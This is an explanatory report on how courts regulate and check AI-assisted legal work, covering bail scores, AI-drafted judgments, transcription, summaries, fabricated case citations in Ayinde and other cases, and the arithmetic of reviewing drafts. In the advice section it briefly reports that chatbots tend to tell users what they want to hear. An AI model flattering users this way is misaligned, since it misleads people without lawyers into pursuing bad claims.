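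The High Court of Kerala, in southern India, took the opposite approach in a July 2025 policy for the state's lower courts. The policy forbids judges and staff from using AI to reach any finding, order or judgment, limits them to approved tools, and requires courts to record each use and how a person checked the output. Breaking it can lead to disciplinary action. Of the four documents, only Kerala's would give an investigator much to examine afterwards, though the record is reliable only if people fill it in honestly.

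### A bail score

If a sheriff sees a score like the PSA before she decides whether Reid goes home, the tool that produced it may not count as AI. In discussing voting-advice websites, the European Commission notes that a static questionnaire with fixed scoring would not qualify as an AI system, and the PSA's nine-item checklist looks much the same. A random forest like Pennsylvania's almost certainly would qualify. In an EU country it would then be high-risk and could not be exempted, because it profiles people. The Commission also treats criminal courts as law-enforcement authorities for this purpose, so a second entry in Annex III, which covers the risk of reoffending, would also apply. Since February 2025 the Act has banned systems that predict crime solely from profiling or personality traits, so a tool's designers would need to show that theirs relies on more than that.

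The checklist would still come under data protection law, where the question is whether the sheriff really makes the decision. If a court adopted the SCHUFA test, it could not reliably judge how strongly she drew on the score from how often she agreed with it. The Dane County commissioners agreed with the PSA's advice almost as often when they had not seen it. An accused person cannot make that comparison unless a court has run an experiment in which some decisions are made without the advice.

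Ordinary bail law may protect Reid better than the rules on automated decisions. A score of 4 out of 6 would not by itself satisfy the Scottish bail test or supply the reasons that a refusal requires. If the sheriff refuses bail on that basis alone, Reid can appeal without proving anything about automation.

### A judgment signed unread

If a judge signs a software-drafted judgment without opening it, the decision is solely automated under British data protection law because it had no meaningful human involvement. An EU court would very likely reach the same conclusion. In Colombia, the judgment would violate due process because the software replaced the judge's reasoning. In Kerala, signing it this way would be a disciplinary offence.

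Article 6 supports the same conclusion, because the human rights court expects a tribunal to examine the parties' arguments and evidence properly. In *Kraska v Switzerland* (1993), one of the judges had complained during deliberations that he had not managed to read the whole file. The court found no breach on the facts, since nothing showed that the judges had failed to examine the appeal with care. A judge who reads nothing has no such defence, whether AI or a human clerk wrote the draft.

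It is hard to tell whether a judge edited an AI draft before signing it. The signed judgment looks like any other, and judges in England have no general duty to disclose how they prepared it. The Los Angeles policy would, in principle, require disclosure, because an unedited ruling consists entirely of AI output, but only the judge who ignored the duty to edit it would know that. A log showing when the judge opened the draft and what she changed would be better evidence than her signature, although it would also let court managers watch how judges work.

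### A small claim decided with both parties' consent

Finally, suppose that a builder and a café owner disagree about a £900 invoice and both ask for a program to decide. The GDPR allows this if their consent is explicit and they can still ask for a human to intervene, and British law would generally allow it even without consent. The AI Act's high-risk duties apply regardless of consent, so in an EU country the software would still have to meet them.

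People can also waive their rights under Article 6, but the waiver must be clear and freely given. In *Deweer v Belgium* (1980), a butcher paid a fine instead of going to trial because the authorities would otherwise have closed his shop until the trial. The human rights court held that he had not freely given up his right to a hearing. A café owner who chooses software over a judge because it is cheaper has probably made a valid waiver, but this is less clear if the owner would have to wait two years for a judge.

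Vos thinks new legislation on AI in courts is likely. In August he still insisted on the parties' informed consent, warning lawyers in Sydney against autonomous machine judgments without it (Sinha, 2026, *UK judge says AI will decide cases*).

In Scotland today, the parties' agreement cannot give a program the powers of a sheriff. They also cannot appoint it as an arbitrator, because the Arbitration (Scotland) Act 2010 allows only an individual to act as one. The builder and the café owner could still sign a contract to accept whatever figure the program produces, much as people agree to accept a surveyor's valuation. But if the café owner then refused to pay, the builder would have to sue on that contract in the sheriff court.

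## Which AI-assisted legal work needs a human check, and what makes the check effective?

Nearly all AI-assisted legal work needs some check, but who can do it and what material they need depend on the task. For example, a judge reviewing a software-drafted order before signing it can spot a garbled sentence by reading the draft, but she has to go back to the case papers to spot a missing fact.

### Transcripts, translations and document review

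Suppose a witness says "I did not see him hit her" and the transcription software drops the "not". The sentence is still good English, so someone who reads only the transcript is unlikely to notice the error. The witness might notice, and if the court keeps its recordings, anyone who doubts the line can quickly check it. But people are unlikely to replay a six-hour hearing without a reason to suspect an error.

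Live translation is harder to check. If an accused man says he pushed past someone and the software translates this as "I pushed him", neither the man nor the sheriff can spot the mistake. Only someone who speaks both languages could, and the interpreter whom the software replaced might have been the only such person in the room. If Scotland's court service published the error rates from its trials of both tasks, lawyers could better decide when to ask for the recording or a human interpreter.

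In a large civil case, each side may have to search millions of emails for the ones it must hand over. Lawyers in England's business courts already use AI for this, as the High Court's *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025) notes. If the software wrongly rejects an email, the other side never learns that it exists. But people searching by hand also miss a lot. In 2011 Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack compared the two methods on data from a research exercise. Teams using a kind of software much older than language models found about 77% of the relevant documents on average, while people who read everything found about 59%.

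Lawyers can check software that screens emails for relevance by reading a random sample of the ones it rejected. If it rejected 500,000 emails and three of 1,000 sampled are relevant, it probably missed roughly 1,500. The lawyers can then decide, without reading every rejected email, whether to search again.

### What a summary leaves out

Suppose software condenses a 40-page file on Shaw to one page. The summary correctly gives his age, his record and last year's missed court date, but omits the hospital letter on page 31 of the file. The sheriff can check every sentence in the summary within a few minutes, especially if each one links to its source, and she will find nothing wrong. She would have to read the file to discover the letter, and then she would no longer need the summary.

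Invented facts are easier to find than omissions, but lawyers sometimes miss them too. The Straits Times' *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal* describes a New Mexico lawyer who gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript of a murder trial and expected "a bulletproof summary". The brief he filed for his client, who was serving a life sentence, contained testimony from witnesses who did not exist. In September 2026 the state's Supreme Court held the lawyer in contempt and fined him $5,000. Searching the transcript for each witness's name would have exposed the invented ones in minutes, but it would not have revealed a real witness whom the summary had left out.

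Nielsen and colleagues suggest software that keeps the whole document on the screen and highlights the important parts. The sheriff might still skip page 31 if nothing on it were highlighted, but she would have it in front of her. A court could also show the summary to both sides before the hearing. Shaw's solicitor knows about the letter and would see at once that the summary had left it out. An accused person without a solicitor would be much less likely to get this protection.

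### Cases that do not exist

Citations follow a fixed format, so a language model can easily imitate them. No lawyer knows every past case, so the only way to tell whether an unfamiliar one exists is to look it up, as the French researcher Damien Charlotin points out in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

Frederick Ayinde wanted Haringey council in London to house him while it reviewed its decision that he had no priority need. In a written argument, his barrister cited five cases that do not exist. One of them, *El Gendi*, had the reference number of a real case about a charity's business rates. The barrister also misstated the housing statute by describing the council's power to provide accommodation as a duty.

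The council's solicitor searched for the cases, could not find them and wrote to the charity that represented Mr Ayinde. After a second letter, the barrister drafted a reply that dismissed the citations as "cosmetic errors". The charity's solicitor had "I" changed to "we" and allowed the reply to be sent. A judge ordered the barrister and the charity to pay the council £2,000 each. According to the Law Gazette, he also said that the ground was potentially good and the medical evidence strong, and asked why anyone would put a fake case in.

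The barrister, who was still in training, denied using AI for her research. She later accepted that she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising what they were. The High Court thought she had either deliberately cited fake cases or used AI and untruthfully denied it. Either would be contempt of court. The court referred her to her regulator but decided not to start contempt proceedings, partly because she was so junior and partly because of questions about her supervision.

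The same judgment covers an £89.4 million claim against Qatar National Bank. The claimant did his own legal research, partly with AI, and his solicitor relied on it without checking. Of 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that do not exist, including one attributed to the judge who was reading the citations. Many of the other cases did not contain the words quoted from them or did not support the argument. A court assistant listed the errors.

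Lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against an authoritative source, such as the National Archives' free database of judgments. A tax tribunal had suggested that litigants could also reduce the risk by telling the chatbot not to answer if it was unsure, but the High Court doubted that this would help much. The High Court also concluded that guidance to lawyers was not enough on its own, since there was already plenty of it.

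A checker who only confirms that each case exists will miss subtler errors. Doughty Street Chambers describes a trade mark dispute in which one document cited only real cases, but three of its quotations did not appear in them. Specialist research tools, which retrieve real legal documents and then write an answer from them, reduce the problem but do not remove it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues in which such tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Those rates included answers that cited real sources for claims the sources did not support. The tools have changed since those tests, so the current rates may well be lower.

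### How common are they?

Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) reports that it grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 that December. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it had reached 2,334 by 23 November 2026. But the number of new cases per quarter fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools, and he doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered.

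The slowdown is encouraging but hard to interpret, because Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, generally includes a case only if a court has found or implied that somebody relied on made-up material. If models now produce fewer fake cases and more misreadings of real ones, courts will notice fewer of their errors, and the database's count will fall faster than the number of errors.

Most of the people responsible for fake AI citations are not lawyers, at least in the United Kingdom. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) provisionally attributes 64 of 100 confirmed or suspected incidents to people representing themselves and 18 to lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. Courts increasingly expect the same care from both groups. MFMac (2026) reports that a Scottish sheriff extended the duty to check AI research to litigants without lawyers. But that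 duty is of limited use to people who don't know how to check. One woman who cited nine fake decisions in an English tax appeal had never heard of the free websites where she could have looked them up.

### Advice and pleadings

The client may be the only person who ever sees a chatbot's legal advice. If the chatbot wrongly tells a tenant that she has no claim, she will probably not sue, so no opponent or judge can correct the error and no database will record it. Pentland warns that chatbots often give Scottish users English law and tend to tell people what they want to hear. Scottish Legal News' *Sheriff warns against AI-generated arguments after fake cases cited* describes a Scottish appeal in which the judge regretted that 11 pages of apparently software-generated argument had encouraged a woman to believe in a bad claim. A lawyer could have told her that the claim was bad before she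 appealed, but people often turn to chatbots because they can't afford a lawyer.

Faults in pleadings, the documents that set out each side's case, are more visible because the opponent has a strong reason to look for them. In *Mark Jennings v NatWest Group plc* (Sheriff Appeal Court, 2025), a man without a lawyer wanted the bank to remove Pride material from a branch in Kent and pay him £35,000, arguing that the display harmed him because of his disabilities and Catholic faith. He used ChatGPT to prepare his appeal submissions, and at least three of the cases they cited appear not to exist.

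Mr Jennings would have lost the appeal even if the fake cases had been genuine, because he had sued the parent company in Edinburgh and never explained how it controlled the layout of a branch that another company ran. He had to pay the bank's expenses. His submissions were largely general legal propositions with little connection to the facts, and the judge found that they had served to "complicate and obscure the true analysis of the issues". He needed somebody to tell him early on that he was suing the wrong company, which citation-checking software would not have done.

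A client can suffer from a lawyer's mistake with AI without knowing the cause. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI "Hallucinated Cases" Lead to $47K Sanctions* (2026) quotes an Alabama federal judge who found that a lawyer had lied about keeping his clients informed of his misuse of AI and the risk to their case.

### Orders and judgments

A draft order can contain the wrong name, sum, date or condition. If a bail order bans a man from the wrong street, the police may arrest him for breaching a condition the sheriff never imposed. The sheriff can check the draft against her decision, and anyone who was at the hearing can also spot the error. In an undefended debt case, the debtor was not there, so the creditor may be the only party who reads the order before it takes effect.

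Draft judgments can fail in more ways, as two American federal judges discovered in July 2025. In Mississippi, Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a state law that restricted diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. His order named parties not in the case and quoted words not in the law. In New Jersey, Julien Neals's ruling in a shareholders' claim against the drug company CorMedix contained invented quotations and misstated the outcomes of other cases. Lawyers in the two cases noticed the errors, and both judges withdrew their rulings.

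The judges explained themselves in letters to Senator Charles Grassley, who published them that October. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help with the draft. Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT for research, against the rules of his chambers. Both judges had a review process, but the drafts went out before it was complete. These incidents are evidence that staff can bypass a review, but they are little help in estimating how many errors a completed review would have caught.

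Wingate responded by requiring a second clerk to review every draft independently and staff to attach a printed copy of each case the draft cites. Neals replaced his spoken ban on AI with a written one. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*, reports that on 22 October 2026 an appeal court vacated an injunction Wingate had granted against the same law and ordered the case reassigned.

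Errors can also pass from a lawyer's papers into a judge's decision. Charlotin lists both a lawyer and a judge as users of AI material in *H.C. v. Contreras*, a California case that an appeal court reversed in May 2026. Invented quotations can also have other sources. A Scottish employment tribunal amended its ruling in a nurse's case after a woman complained that it misquoted her own earlier case. GB News' *Sandie Peggie ruling contains SECOND ‘made-up AI quote’* reports suspicions that AI was used, but nobody has established where the words came from.

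| Task | Typical error | Does it show on the page? | Cost to the party | Who can catch it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription | A missing "not" | Only if the sentence stops making sense | The court misreads the evidence | The speaker, or anyone with the recording |
| Translation | A changed meaning | Not to someone who knows one language | The court disbelieves or misunderstands a witness | Someone who knows both languages |
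| Document review | A relevant email rejected | No | Lost evidence | Someone who samples the rejected documents |
| Summary | An omitted fact | No | The judge never considers the fact | Someone who has read the source |
| Legal research | A fake or misused case | Rarely | Costs and lost credibility | Anyone who reads the cited case |
| Advice | The wrong country's law | Not to the client | A good claim dropped or a bad one pursued | A lawyer, if the client has one |
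| Pleadings | A missing link between law and facts | Yes, to a lawyer | Dismissal, and the other side's expenses | The opponent or the judge |
| Draft order | A wrong name, sum or condition | Only beside the decision or the papers | Wrongful payment or arrest | The judge, or a party who attended |
| Draft judgment | An invented quotation or an ignored argument | Partly | Defeat for a bad reason, then an appeal | The judge, then the parties |

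### How many errors get through

Suppose software drafts 1,000 orders for a court, and 20 of them (2%) contain a material error. If reviewers catch 70% of the faulty orders, six still go out, compared with 14 if they catch only 30%.

Whether six or 14 is acceptable depends partly on what would happen without the software. If sheriffs make a material error in 1% of the orders they write themselves, they issue ten faulty orders in every 1,000. The software is then safer than the old method only if reviewers catch more than half of its errors, which the good reviewers do and the poor ones do not.

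Checking must also take less time than drafting would have, or the court saves no time. Suppose a sheriff needs 30 minutes to write an order herself. If a careful check takes 20 minutes and catches 70% of errors, she saves ten minutes an order, or about 167 hours over the 1,000 orders. If a quick check takes five minutes and catches 30%, she saves about 417 hours. The quick check saves 250 more hours but lets through eight more faulty orders, so the court saves about 31 extra hours for each additional faulty order. That trade-off might be reasonable if the typical error is a misspelt address that a clerk can correct in minutes, but it is terrible if the error keeps someone in prison.

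Software that drafts judgments saves a judge less time than it seems to, because she still has to read the papers. It can save only the time she would have spent writing. If it appears to save more, she has probably stopped reading the papers.

A second reviewer could help a great deal. If two people each independently catch 70% of the errors, only about two of the 20 get through. But people tend to rely on each other. Blaze News' *Livid judge cancels trial and busts lawyers for faking briefs with AI* (2026) describes a Mississippi fee dispute in which both sides filed fake citations. On each side, one lawyer used AI and another signed the filing electronically without reviewing it, so the second signature made the filing look to the court as if it had been checked more carefully than it had.

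### What makes a check work

The best-supported requirement is that the person checking has access to the sources. The council's solicitor in Ayinde exposed the fake cases by looking for them. Courts could make this easier by requiring every citation to link to an official database. Copies supplied by a lawyer are less reliable. In the 2023 American case *Mata v Avianca*, the judge asked for the missing decisions and the lawyers handed in text that ChatGPT had written.

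A judge should also form her own view before she reads the draft. The anchoring experiments support this, though there seems to be no published experiment on draft judgments. Deciding first may not be enough, because the Shenzhen judges did so and could still miss errors in the model's reasoning. A judge could guard against this by writing down her main reasons as well as her conclusion, then checking the draft for anything that doesn't match them.

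The evidence on how time pressure affects checking is mostly anecdotal. Law&Crime's *Court gives attorney record fine for error-filled brief 'fabricated' by AI* describes an Oregon lawyer who was ill, had run out of extensions and left a brief to his staff. It contained at least 15 fake citations. Other lawyers with heavy caseloads face the same temptation to hand off the work. Roberts (2026), in *Critical Case Studies*, introduces a study of overworked public defenders who consider AI for research, document review and drafting. They would gain the most from faster drafts but have the least time to check them. A court could get better evidence by measuring how many errors its reviewers catch in five, ten and 20 minutes.

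Whoever finds an error must be able to stop the filing or withdraw it. In Ayinde, a paralegal repeatedly asked the barrister for copies of the five cases cited in the argument. The High Court found that she had acted properly, but she had no power to withdraw the argument. In a Louisiana case described by The Straits Times, a law clerk found fabricated quotations in a lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it, and the judge found seven more false or misrepresented quotations. These cases suggest that finding an error achieves little if the person in charge ignores it, though they don't prove that giving junior staff more authority would prevent such filings. One fake quotation should also prompt a check of the whole document.

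Courts will not know how well these checks work unless they audit them. A policy alone is weak evidence. The Alabama lawyer's firm had one but could not explain how it had enforced it. A court could recheck a random 100 of the 1,000 signed orders, but with so few errors the result would be hard to interpret. Even if 14 of the 1,000 orders were faulty, there would be a 23% chance that the sample contained none of them.

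Planting known errors in drafts would work better. If a court planted 50 and removed any that reviewers missed before the orders went out, good reviewers would find about 35 and poor ones about 15. Planted errors would also keep reviewers alert. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images for tools missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. People who review drafts with a 2% error rate may become careless in the same way, though reading an order differs from searching an image.

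Telling the parties that AI was used gives them a reason to look for mistakes, but it does not prevent mistakes. A Canadian court requires lawyers to declare their use of AI, yet a lawyer there still filed fake cases, apparently from a specialist immigration-law tool, according to Solicitors Journal's *Can artificial intelligence be trusted for legal research?*. In England, Lord Justice Birss has suggested that lawyers might certify that their pleadings contain no AI content or that they have verified any that they do contain, the New Law Journal reports. Nobody seems to have measured whether opponents catch more errors after a disclosure. Disclosure would probably help most with summaries, where a party may be the only person who knows what is missing.

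These checks all depend on people who still know the law well enough to question a confidently worded draft. The Scottish law firm Thorntons describes how one of its solicitors recognised a case that a litigant had misused and could immediately explain what it had decided. In UNSW's *AI Insider* (2026), the law professor Lyria Bennett Moses shares Briggs's worry that judges could lose such skills, even if AI only writes drafts for them to edit. Pentland has a related worry about junior lawyers, because larger Scottish firms now use AI for research and drafting that juniors used to learn from.

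There is little direct evidence that lawyers or judges are losing skill from using AI. The closest evidence comes from medicine. In a 2025 study of Polish clinics, doctors performing colonoscopies without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before the clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something other than AI may explain the fall, and the result may not apply to legal drafting. A simple safeguard would be for a court to have its judges write one order in ten without software. This would keep them in practice and show the court how long unaided drafting takes and how often it contains mistakes.
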